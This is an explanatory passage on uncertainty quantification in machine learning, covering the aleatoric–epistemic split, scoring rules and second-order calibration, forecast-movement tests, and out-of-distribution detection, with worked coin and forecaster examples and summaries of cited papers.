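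Shen and colleagues propose training many networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty does shrink as data accumulate, but the method loses much of the computational advantage that made evidential networks attractive.

Under both critiques, an evidential network might still rank inputs usefully, giving unfamiliar images higher uncertainty than familiar ones, even if the figures themselves are arbitrary. A later benchmark in *probly* (2026) provides evidence against this. Hofman, Damke and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Evidential networks were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images, while deep ensembles were among the best. Evidential networks were also worse than a single ordinary network at identifying which of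 their own answers to withhold. Despite the blind spots their members share, ensembles are the better practical choice when enough computing power is available.

### Whether the distinction is real

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what can be measured, so better estimates would not settle where it falls. Gruber and colleagues point out that someone who could measure a fair die's starting position and every rotation could predict the roll, even though it is a textbook case of chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example from ordinary data analysis, in which two classes overlap when a model uses one measurement of each object, so some objects could belong to either. Adding a second measurement separates the classes and removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty tends to rise because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

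An unknown digit of π is fixed, and a short calculation would reveal it, so a person's uncertainty about it is pure ignorance. But if the networks in an ensemble learn from a list of positions and digits and find no pattern, each will give every one of the ten digits a 10% chance. Under the formula, all 3.32 bits of uncertainty then count as chance and none as ignorance, as they would for a fair ten-sided die. Johnson and colleagues use π to show a further complication for models that answer in sentences. A model may give a low probability to the reply that a certain digit is 7 either because it cannot identify the digit or because it can, but divides the probability among many equally good replies, such as the remark that the digit is odd.

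*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty reflects a decision about where to stop refining a model, not a property of the world. That view has a limit in physics, because standard quantum mechanics contains randomness that no richer description would remove (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026).

Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept most of this but still defend the distinction. They hold that the two kinds of uncertainty are not absolute, but are clear enough to separate once somebody has fixed the inputs, the possible answers and the candidate models. They also grant that, as with the single bets discussed earlier, the distinction matters mainly when the decision-maker can refuse, wait or collect more data. This defence is reasonable for a fixed task, but it means that any estimate of ignorance depends on choices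 the model's developer has already made.

Young argues that the trouble persists even when all of that is fixed, because researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove but measure it by mutual information. Suppose a forecaster must predict the coin from the box but can practise only with a separate fair coin. The forecaster has 1 bit of ignorance by the measure but none by the definition, since a million tosses of the fair coin would not reduce it, even though one toss of the coin from the box would remove it all. Defenders can reply that "more data" means any data, but Young points out that in practical systems it usually means more of the same. A system that collects more of the same examples whenever ignorance is high would collect them forever in this case. Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data would reduce from ignorance that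 only a different source would. A beginner who practises only arithmetic has the second kind of ignorance about the Noetherian rings question.

New data can even increase the measured ignorance. In another of Young's examples, restated with coins, someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and asks how the second landed. Seeing the first coin wouldn't help, so the 1 bit of uncertainty counts as chance. Then a witness reveals that the two coins match. The forecast for the second coin is still 50%, but seeing the first would now settle it, so the whole bit counts as ignorance.

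### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) blame the confusion on using only two terms for more than two quantities. They find that influential work uses "epistemic" for a model's uncertainty about its weights, for the information an outcome would give about those weights, and for how much unlimited data would reduce the model's predictive uncertainty. These quantities can differ greatly. For example, many settings of the weights may give identical predictions, so a model can have little uncertainty about its answer even when it has a lot about its weights.

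They also regard the two parts of the entropy formula as estimates, which can be badly wrong when data are scarce. For the untested coin, the formula gives 0.28 bits of ignorance, but this is an average over what the coin might be. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave the whole bit of uncertainty in place, and if it always lands heads, they will remove all of it. On this account, an estimate of chance made from little data is partly a product of ignorance, which may explain why other researchers have found in practice that the two estimates are "entangled" and tend to rise and fall together instead of measuring separate things.

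Their alternative begins with a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. They define uncertainty as the loss a forecaster expects after choosing the best available action. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is the logarithmic score common in machine learning. The reducible part is how much a specified supply of new data would lower the expected loss.

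The earlier bet paid £10 for calling a toss correctly. Unlimited practice tosses would not lower the expected loss for the fair coin, but would lower it by £2.50 for the untested coin and £5 for the coin from the box. These amounts are the reducible uncertainty. If the forecaster can practise only with some other coin, the reducible uncertainty is zero in all three cases. This avoids Young's contradiction because the forecaster has to say where the data will come from before calling any uncertainty reducible.

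Evidence on whether the traditional split helps in practice is mixed. The natural test is active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next. The model learns little from labels that are down to pure chance, so it should do better by choosing examples where its uncertainty comes from ignorance. Gruber and colleagues cite an experiment in which this worked, and Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing by mutual information beat choosing by total entropy, even where mutual information was the worse estimate of what unlimited data would achieve. They suggest that it succeeds because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next example. But in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, choosing by total uncertainty did at least as well as choosing by the epistemic part, and on two tabular data sets most methods did no better than choosing at random.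 They warn that a strategy can be no better than the estimate it relies on, and that rankings change considerably from one data set to another.

The decision-based approach does not remove that dependence. Nobody knows in advance what new data will show, so in practice the model has to simulate them from its current predictions. If the model omits a possibility, the simulation will also omit it, and the model will estimate that it has little to learn from the examples that would prove it wrong.

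## Whether a report of one's own ignorance can be tested

Suppose that Dan and Eve each give 1,000 coins a 50% chance of landing heads. Dan says that every coin is fair. Eve says that each coin was drawn at random from a box in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Someone tosses every coin once and counts about 500 heads, as both expected. No number of coins tossed once each can show who is right, because a fair coin and a coin drawn at random from the box have the same chance of landing heads on a single toss.

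The same problem arises wherever each case has only one recorded outcome. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that looks at X-rays and gives many patients a 50% chance of needing a cast. If half of them need one, the model is calibrated. But the records would look the same whether all the scans were ambiguous, or half clearly showed the need for a cast and the other half clearly did not, with the model unable to tell which.

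### Why no score rewards honesty about ignorance

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If some other score did the same for second-order uncertainty, developers could train models to report it. Statisticians call a score proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. A short argument shows that no score based on single outcomes can be strictly proper for second-order reports:

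1. A forecaster reports a distribution over a coin's chance of heads. The report earns a penalty *H* if the coin lands heads and *T* if it lands tails.
2. If the forecaster's beliefs about the chance of heads average *m*, the expected penalty is *m* × *H* + (1 − *m*) × *T*.
3. Those beliefs enter the formula only through *m*, so their spread makes no difference.
4. Dan and Eve both have an *m* of 50%, so any report that is best for Dan is also best for Eve.
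5. Their honest reports differ, so honesty cannot be the single best choice for both.

The argument applies to any penalty that depends only on the report and one outcome, as long as forecasters want the lowest expected penalty.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), found the problem in penalties that developers were already using to train evidential networks. One such penalty averages the Brier score over the reported distribution. Dan's report puts all its weight on 50%, so his penalty is 0.25 however the coin lands. Eve's report puts half its weight on 0% and half on 100%, so her penalty is the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5. Eve would halve her penalty by pretending that the coins are fair. If developers add the usual penalty for narrow distributions, Dan may lower his total penalty by pretending to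 be unsure.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a sequel by the same researchers, extends the result to two broad classes of penalty: those that fall whenever the report's average gives more probability to what happened, and certain penalties that favour spread-out reports. The researchers concede that these classes leave some penalties out, though the five steps above cover those too. Their theorem also wrongly states that penalties in the first class cannot even be proper. The ordinary Brier score, applied to the report's average, belongs to that class and is proper. It gives Dan and Eve the same penalty, so it neither discourages nor rewards Eve's honesty.

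Bengs and colleagues say the difficulty arises because a second-order report is about probabilities, but the score compares it with an outcome. Scoring would be easy if someone could reveal a coin's true chance of heads, but for most real questions nobody can reveal the true probability. The researchers conclude that a model can represent its ignorance only by starting from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, and that this prior affects how much ignorance the model reports.

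### Scoring a range

Forecasters who report a range of probabilities face a similar obstacle. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous score with ordinary numerical values is strictly proper for forecasts consisting of a lower and an upper probability. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that two views held by James Joyce are incompatible, namely that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that rational beliefs can be ranges.

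Betting prices are an imperfect test of how little a person knows, because they also depend on the opponent. A person who knows little should leave a wide gap between the price at which they would buy a bet and the price at which they would sell it. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a bookmaker who must offer prices to someone who already knows the answer. The only safe prices are zero for buying and the full prize for selling. Even a bookmaker with excellent evidence for a probability of 60% would choose these prices, so here the gap does not show how much evidence the bookmaker has.

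One proposal is to ask a person which single forecasts they would find acceptable under an ordinary strictly proper score. If they accept a forecast whenever it is best according to some probability in their range, then the acceptable forecasts are exactly the range. The method fails if they judge forecasts in other ways. Someone who wants the best worst-case Brier score will say 50% whenever their range includes 50%, so a person with a range of 20% to 90% gives the same answer as a person who is sure the probability is 50%. Even when people use the first rule, the score applies to one forecast at a time and does not penalise them for listing too few.

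Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reply that the impossibility results leave out the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster whose belief is a range of probabilities often cannot tell which of two reports would score better, because each scores better under some probabilities in the range. The user can resolve this by announcing how they will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging it or preparing for the worst. But a forecaster who knew the exact rule could tailor the report to it, so the user announces only the odds of using each of several rules.

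Suppose, for example, that the user will pick the bottom or the top of the range at random and apply the Brier score to that figure. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% does best by reporting both ends truthfully, but only if the forecaster accepts the user's pick and treats the chance as 50% when it is the bottom and 70% when it is the top. Outcomes cannot confirm the report. On coins tossed once each, a range of 0% to 100% would receive an average penalty of 0.5 and a single figure of 50% would receive 0.25, whether or not the coins were fair.

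### Two answers to each question

Tossing each coin twice can settle the dispute between Dan and Eve. A fair coin lands the same way twice half the time, and a coin from the box always does. If ten coins in a row each land the same way twice and Dan still thinks they are fair, he must believe he has seen a 1-in-1,024 coincidence.

A trained model's report of its own ignorance can be tested with two independent answers to the same question, such as labels from two people who looked at the same photograph. Johnson and colleagues use such pairs to define and achieve second-order calibration. Their definition groups together all the questions that a model cannot tell apart. The model is second-order calibrated if, for each group, its stated probability equals the average of the true probabilities and its stated variance equals their variance. Ordinary calibration requires only the first condition.

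Their main theorem is that a model is second-order calibrated about single answers exactly when it is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, at predicting pairs. The variance comes from the pair covariance. For two tosses of a coin, this is the predicted chance of two heads minus the product of the predicted chances of heads on each toss. If a coin's true chance of heads is *p*, its chance of two heads is *p*². Over a group of coins, the covariance is therefore the average of *p*² minus the square of the average *p*, which is the variance of *p*.

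| Coin | Heads on first toss | Two heads | Pair covariance | Heads on second toss after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50% | 25% | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 50% |
| Untested, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 33.3% | 0.333 − 0.25 = 0.083 | 66.7% |
| From the box | 50% | 50% | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 100% |

Johnson and colleagues' *Experts Don't Cheat* takes its title from a comparison between a model that sees the first answer before predicting the second and a student who peeks at someone else's work. The two answers are independent once the true probability is fixed, so someone who knows that probability gains nothing from seeing the first answer. If seeing it improves the model's second prediction, the model didn't know the probability. A calibrated model uses the first answer whenever it helps, so an unchanged prediction indicates that the model already knew the probability.

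Training requires only a small change. The developer shows the model pairs of answers and applies a standard proper score to each pair as a single outcome. The impossibility argument doesn't apply, because Dan and Eve expect different pairs and an honest report now has a measurable advantage.

Once trained, the model proposes an answer, treats it as if an expert had given it, and recalculates its probability. The model's confidence is the original probability divided by the recalculated one. Suppose a user asks for a fact about some digit of π, and experts answer "it's odd" one time in ten when the digit is odd. A model that correctly assigns 100% probability to the digit being odd gives this answer a 10% chance both before and after recalculating, so the ratio is 1. A model that assigns 50% each to odd and even gives it 5% before and 10% after, so the ratio is 0.5. Both initial probabilities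 are low, but only the 5% reflects ignorance. For a calibrated model, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of its answers that an expert would never give.

An outsider can also use pairs to check a badly calibrated forecaster. The outsider counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, subtracts the forecast from each result, and multiplies the two differences. With a forecast of 50%, the product is 0.25 if the tosses match and −0.25 if they don't. It averages zero for fair coins and 0.25 for coins from the box. In general, the average product estimates the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, even though nobody sees the true chance. If a forecaster states a variance of 0.05 and the products average 0.2, the stated variance is too small by a factor of four.

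### Tests on images and sentences

Johnson and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs. More than 50 people had assigned each photograph to one of ten categories, such as cats or trucks, and the models predicted the share of people who would choose each category. Because each photograph had so many labels, the researchers could compare a model's estimated variance with its squared error on photographs held back from training. They then made the task harder by adding categories and scrambling the centre of each picture. The table gives totals across all categories.

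| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting pairs (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| One network, all doubt counted as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

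The ensemble understated its error by a factor of about four on the original task and more than ten on the harder one. Its ordinary calibration error was 0.03 both times and its stated variance did not change, so neither figure showed that its predictions had become much worse. On the original task, the second-order calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated variance and squared error, was 0.009 for the best pair method, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.377 for the evidential network. The pair method lost no accuracy, identifying 94.9% of the photographs correctly, the same as the ensemble.

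The last row of the table assumes that every question has one certain answer. That is reasonable for a quiz with an answer key, since the key always gives the same answer and any 50% prediction must be due to ignorance. The assumption fails for photographs that people find ambiguous.

For the test on language, the researchers trained a small model (19 million parameters) on pairs of true statements about the digits of π and sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the theorem's limit. Filtering out statements with a poor confidence ratio kept more of them, at a similar or lower error rate, than filtering by raw probability or by how many samples agreed in meaning. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and rarely reached about 10,000, mostly after a malformed statement. The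 guarantee requires calibration over pairs of whole sentences, and this model did not achieve this even in a tiny artificial language.

In another experiment, a model learned to cross a grid by imitating experts who always knew which part of a frozen lake was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe part only half the time. When that part was hidden, seeing an expert's route over the ice would have given the model information about where it was safe to walk. The model therefore had low confidence in such routes, and the method chose a path around the lake.

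All these results depend on who supplies the answers. If two annotators share a misconception, the model learns to predict the misconception, and its stated variance measures only how well it predicts it. If two beginners guessed independently at the question about Noetherian rings, they would agree only by chance, and the model's uncertainty would look like randomness in the answers. If two algebraists answered instead, they would agree, and the same uncertainty would show up as the model's own ignorance.

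### More than two answers

Two answers reveal the average and variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. Suppose that in one bag, half the coins land heads 25% of the time and half 75%. In a second bag, three-quarters of the coins are fair, one in eight always lands heads and one in eight always lands tails. In both bags, the chance of heads averages 50%, with a variance of 0.0625. Tossing each coin two or three times cannot distinguish the bags. With four tosses, the chance of all heads is 16.0% for the first bag and 17.2% for the second. The entropy formula also gives different results, attributing 0.81 bits to chance for the first bag and 0.75 for the second.

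Ahdritz and colleagues therefore extend the idea to any number of answers. A model has higher-order calibration if, among all the questions for which it reports a given distribution of true probabilities, the true probabilities follow that distribution. They prove that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over those questions, whatever the distribution of the data. An individual X-ray in the group may still be clearer or more ambiguous than the estimate implies.

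With *k* answers per question, researchers can check a weaker property called *k*th-order calibration. This is ordinary calibration when *k* is 1 and Johnson and colleagues' version when *k* is 2, and it approaches the full property as *k* grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Ahdritz and colleagues also give a method for correcting an existing model, but the number of examples it needs grows with the number of possible answer sequences. With ten categories, there are 100 sequences of two answers and 10,000 of four.

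Two answers are enough for some measures of uncertainty. If a researcher measures each coin's uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), the expected Brier score of a perfect forecast, both bags average 0.1875. The researcher needs more answers only for measures such as entropy, which depend on finer details of the distribution.

### Events that happen only once

Researchers can ask several people to label a photograph, or question a large model repeatedly while training a smaller one to imitate it. But they can observe the outcome of a particular patient's illness or a particular election only once. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this as an unavoidable limit on their method.

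The outcome of a similar case, such as another patient with the same test results, is a poor substitute for a second answer about the same case. When two different coins from the box are tossed, both land heads a quarter of the time, as with two tosses of a fair coin. Pairing different coins therefore makes Eve's ignorance look like chance. A second case helps only if it shares the feature that the forecaster doesn't know.

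*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only one outcome per case, but the measure doesn't solve the problem. It counts a model as epistemically calibrated if, among cases where the model reports the same distribution of probabilities, the event happens as often as the distribution's average. This can expose faults that an ordinary calibration check misses. Suppose that an ensemble gives many events an average probability of 70%, and 70% of them happen. The ensemble looks calibrated, but the events might happen 80% of the time where its members agree and 60% where they disagree, and Hoarau's measure would catch that. Among the methods the measure was designed for, random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst in tests on photographs.

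But Dan and Eve both pass whichever coins they have, because half of the tosses land heads. Hoarau also expresses the condition as a match between a model's stated variance and the average squared gap between its individual predictions and the observed frequency. Eve's individual predictions are 0% and 100%. Each is 50 points from the observed 50%, so the squared gap is 0.25, which matches her stated variance even if every coin is fair. The measure therefore tests whether the average forecast is right at each level of stated doubt, but not whether the doubt is justified.

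A forecaster's later forecasts are a more useful substitute for a second answer. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), compare how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the forecast probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. Over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, because a rational forecaster never expects the forecast to move in a particular direction.

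A forecaster might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning and expect a debate to move that figure to 70% or 30% with equal probability.

1. At the debate, the forecast moves by 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared. Uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, also a change of 0.04.
2. At the election, a forecast of 70% moves by 0.3 if the candidate wins and by 0.7 if the candidate loses. The expected squared movement is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and uncertainty falls from 0.21 to zero. A forecast of 30% gives the same result.

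Both totals are 0.25. If the forecaster overreacts, moving to 90% or 10% when the debate justified only 70% or 30%, the expected movement rises to 0.41. If they move only to 55% or 45%, it falls to 0.235. If they move to 70% or 30% at random, the expected movement is 0.33.

The timing of a forecast's movement separates a fair coin from one out of the box. The total does not, since a rational forecast that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 for either coin. If there is a practice toss before the one that counts, the forecast for the box coin moves only at the practice toss, while the forecast for the fair coin moves only afterwards. For the untested coin, the expected movement from one practice toss is 0.028. With unlimited practice it would be 0.083, the same as the coin's pair covariance.

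A forecaster can make second-order uncertainty testable by saying in advance how far a forecast is likely to move by a given date. Someone who says "50%, but probably 30% or 70% after the debate" is predicting a squared movement of 0.04. A researcher can learn little from one question, but with hundreds of them can compare predicted with actual movement and use the totals to check that the movement wasn't just noise. Forecasting tournaments, in which people revise their estimates for months, produce suitable records.

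Poor starting forecasts, as well as bad revisions, can make someone fail the test. If events that a forecaster puts at 10% happen 30% of the time, the movement will be too large even if the forecaster never revises before the outcome. Passing doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who says 50% to every question and changes nothing until the answers arrive will always pass, because each forecast then moves by exactly 0.5 whether or not the event happens. The test also detects only ignorance that incoming evidence removes. A beginner could put a claim about Noetherian rings at 50% all year and correctly predict that the figure won't move, even though asking an algebraist would have changed it to zero.

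## Recognising questions unlike anything seen before

A beginner who cannot judge a claim about Noetherian rings can still notice that it resembles nothing they have studied. Researchers call the equivalent task for a model out-of-distribution detection. The model learns from examples from one source, such as photographs of cats and dogs, and a detector must decide whether each new input comes from the same source. Error rates measured on familiar inputs need not hold for unfamiliar ones. Most detectors give every input a familiarity score and reject those that score below a threshold. Researchers judge detectors by AUROC, here comparing the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs instead of right and wrong answers.

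*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways inputs can be unfamiliar. Under a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a model trained on handwritten digits is given typed ones. Under a semantic shift, the inputs belong to a class absent from the model's training data, so every answer it can give is wrong.

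Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors, because an unfamiliar input can be easy and a familiar one hard. The table gives examples for a model that tells cats from dogs.

| | Model likely to be right | Model likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | clear photograph of a cat | photograph showing both a cat and a dog |
| Unfamiliar input | cartoon of a cat | photograph of an aeroplane |

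An out-of-distribution detector should reject unfamiliar inputs (the bottom row), while an error detector should reject wrong answers (the right-hand column). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should catch wrong answers, whatever kind of input causes them. In its experiments, ranking monitors by how well they spotted unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best one for catching errors. The two tasks also interfere with each other. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when some training labels are wrong, a model's hesitant mistakes on familiar pictures get the same scores as unfamiliar pictures, so a detector cannot tell them apart.

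### Why confidence can grow far from the data

The simplest familiarity score is a classifier's confidence in its top answer, and Li and colleagues find that it still competes with more elaborate methods. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from everything in the training set. The network consists of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. It gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The argument runs as follows:

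1. As long as no unit switches between passing on its number and giving zero, each class's score is a linear function of the input.
2. The points where units switch divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries.
3. A straight line outward from the origin therefore crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region for ever.
4. In that region, every score changes at a constant rate with distance. Unless the top classes change at exactly the same rate, one of them pulls further and further ahead.
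5. Confidence depends on the size of this lead, so it tends to 100%.

For example, if one of two classes gains a score lead of 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, slows this rise but does not stop it. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot move outward indefinitely.

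Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, does give low confidence far from its training data. Each training example contributes to the class scores, and its contribution shrinks as the input gets farther from it. If a single example gives one of two classes a lead of 5 at a distance of 0, confidence in that class might fall from 99.3% there to 86% at a distance of 1 and 52% at a distance of 2. They described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

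*Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) describes a way to lower a ReLU network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The method takes a weighted average of the network's probabilities and an equal probability for every class. The weights come from two other models, which estimate how likely the input is among familiar data and among everything else. If a network with ten classes gives its answer a probability of 99%, but the input is a thousand times as likely under the model of everything else as under the model of familiar data, the combined confidence is (0.99 + 1,000 × 0.1) / 1,001, or about 10%.

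Each of these two models is a mixture of bell curves, and the guarantee requires every curve in the model of everything else to be wider than every curve in the model of familiar data. Wider curves fade more slowly, so they dominate far enough from the familiar data, however confident the network itself is. Meinke and Hein also certified low confidence for whole neighbourhoods around images of random noise. When they searched those neighbourhoods for images that would fool other detectors, each of those detectors failed on at least one dataset.

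The method needs a sample of unfamiliar data, and Meinke and Hein used a collection of 80 million small images. It also measures distance by pixel values, so a photograph of an unknown animal that looks like photographs of known animals may be too close to them for the guarantee to apply.

### Why low density does not mean unfamiliar

Another approach estimates how probable the input itself is, without using the classes. A generative model learns a probability density, which is the amount of probability per unit of volume around each possible input. A detector can then reject inputs with a low density, on the assumption that the training data contained little like them.

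*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that using low density to recognise unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. The researchers trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high for the house numbers. Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way, and an ensemble of five Glow models did no better. Images of a single plain colour had the highest density of any tested.

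Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. The house numbers' pixel values have about the same average as the photographs' but vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution. Making a picture greyer was enough to raise the density the model assigned to it. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this is not a paradox. If familiar data follow a bell curve around zero, unfamiliar data that cluster tightly around zero will fall where the curve is highest.

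A bell curve in many dimensions shows how an input can have a high density and still never occur. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 independent numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are zero. But the square of each number averages 1, so the squares add up to about 1,000, and a typical input lies about √1,000, or 31.6, units from the centre. More than 99.9% of inputs lie between 29 and 34 units away. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times that at 31.6 units, but the region near the centre is so small that the chance of an input lying within half the usual distance is less than 1 in 10¹³⁸.

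Nearly all the inputs fall in a shell that statisticians call the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high as well as unusually low. This rule rejects a list of 1,000 zeros. But it accepts a list of 31.6 followed by 999 zeros, even though a number 31.6 standard deviations from the average would never turn up in practice. That list is at the usual distance from the centre, so its density is ordinary.

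Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give a more general reason to distrust density: it depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to be any length up to one metre. Measured by side, all squares have the same density. Measured by area, a 10 cm square has nine times the density of a 90 cm square, because the areas of small squares are closer together. Measured by the square root of the side, the same 90 cm square has three times the density of the 10 cm one.

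Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give inputs almost any densities, even if the model of the original density is perfect. Another change makes the density equal everywhere, so the typicality rule fails too. They also give an example with ordinary pixel values, in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and the rest are black, but the black pixels' values are spread over a range of colours a thousand times as large as the white pixels' range. The black and white pixels therefore have the same density, and a density test does not reject the white pixels, though a person would notice them at once.

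Critics can answer that nobody chooses coordinates to fool a detector. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that density is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the chosen space. They measured the density of a trained classifier's features instead of pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100, a similar set with different classes, as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 0.87. With the roles reversed, it was 0.73. Density can therefore be useful in a well-chosen space, but choosing one requires some idea of where unfamiliar inputs will fall.

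Other researchers blame errors in the trained models. If photographs of animals and of house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the animal photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, and no change of coordinates could raise it. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest random noise to the pictures would make the two sets overlap. But with so little noise, the correct density of a house number would still be tiny, so model error remains a plausible explanation of the SVHN result. Le Lan and Dinh's argument is stronger where familiar and unfamiliar inputs really overlap.

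Zhang and Wischik recommend dividing an input's density among unfamiliar data by its density among familiar data. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, also shows that no other score separates the two sources better. But someone has to guess what the unfamiliar data will look like. Using only the density among familiar data amounts to guessing that unfamiliar data are spread evenly. Other researchers have based their guess on a large collection of varied images, or on the size of each image after compression, which corrects for the high density of plain images.

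### What familiar examples cannot teach

Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that some such assumption is unavoidable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes and extends this result. In general, a learner that sees only familiar examples cannot find a nearly optimal rule for separating them from unfamiliar ones if the two kinds of input may overlap. For example, if familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0, the best rule rejects high numbers when unfamiliar inputs centre on 2, but low numbers when they centre on −2. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from them which rule to use.

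Fang and colleagues also proved that, for rules of limited complexity, the task can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. They required that some number of examples, fixed in advance, be enough in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri consider a weaker standard, under which the learner must eventually succeed but no limit is set in advance on how many examples it takes. They prove that the task can still be impossible without overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. However many familiar examples the learner is given, unfamiliar inputs might fill the gaps between them.

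The problem is solvable when there is a known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If every unfamiliar input is more than one unit from every familiar one, the learner can accept anything within one unit of an example it has seen and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also fit into a region of known size, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for cases without a gap, if the density of one kind of input doesn't change too abruptly.

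They suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the datasets have such convenient properties. But familiar examples alone cannot show how wide the gap is, and success on one pair of datasets may not carry over to another. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes part of an apparent improvement in detection to recognising which dataset a picture came from. That part disappeared when the unfamiliar dataset changed. The paper also cites earlier benchmarks in which no detector was best across all pairs of datasets.

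### Whether standard detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make the more basic criticism that neither a classifier's confidence nor the distance between an input's features and those of the training data shows whether the input comes from a different source. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which of its known classes to choose, and distance measures whether the input produces unusual features. A classifier has no reason to learn features that don't help it separate the classes it knows, so it may represent an unknown object in the same way as a familiar one.

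In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. A standard detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each class, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Confidence had a different weakness, because classifiers were unsure about familiar photographs containing several objects. It could separate these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

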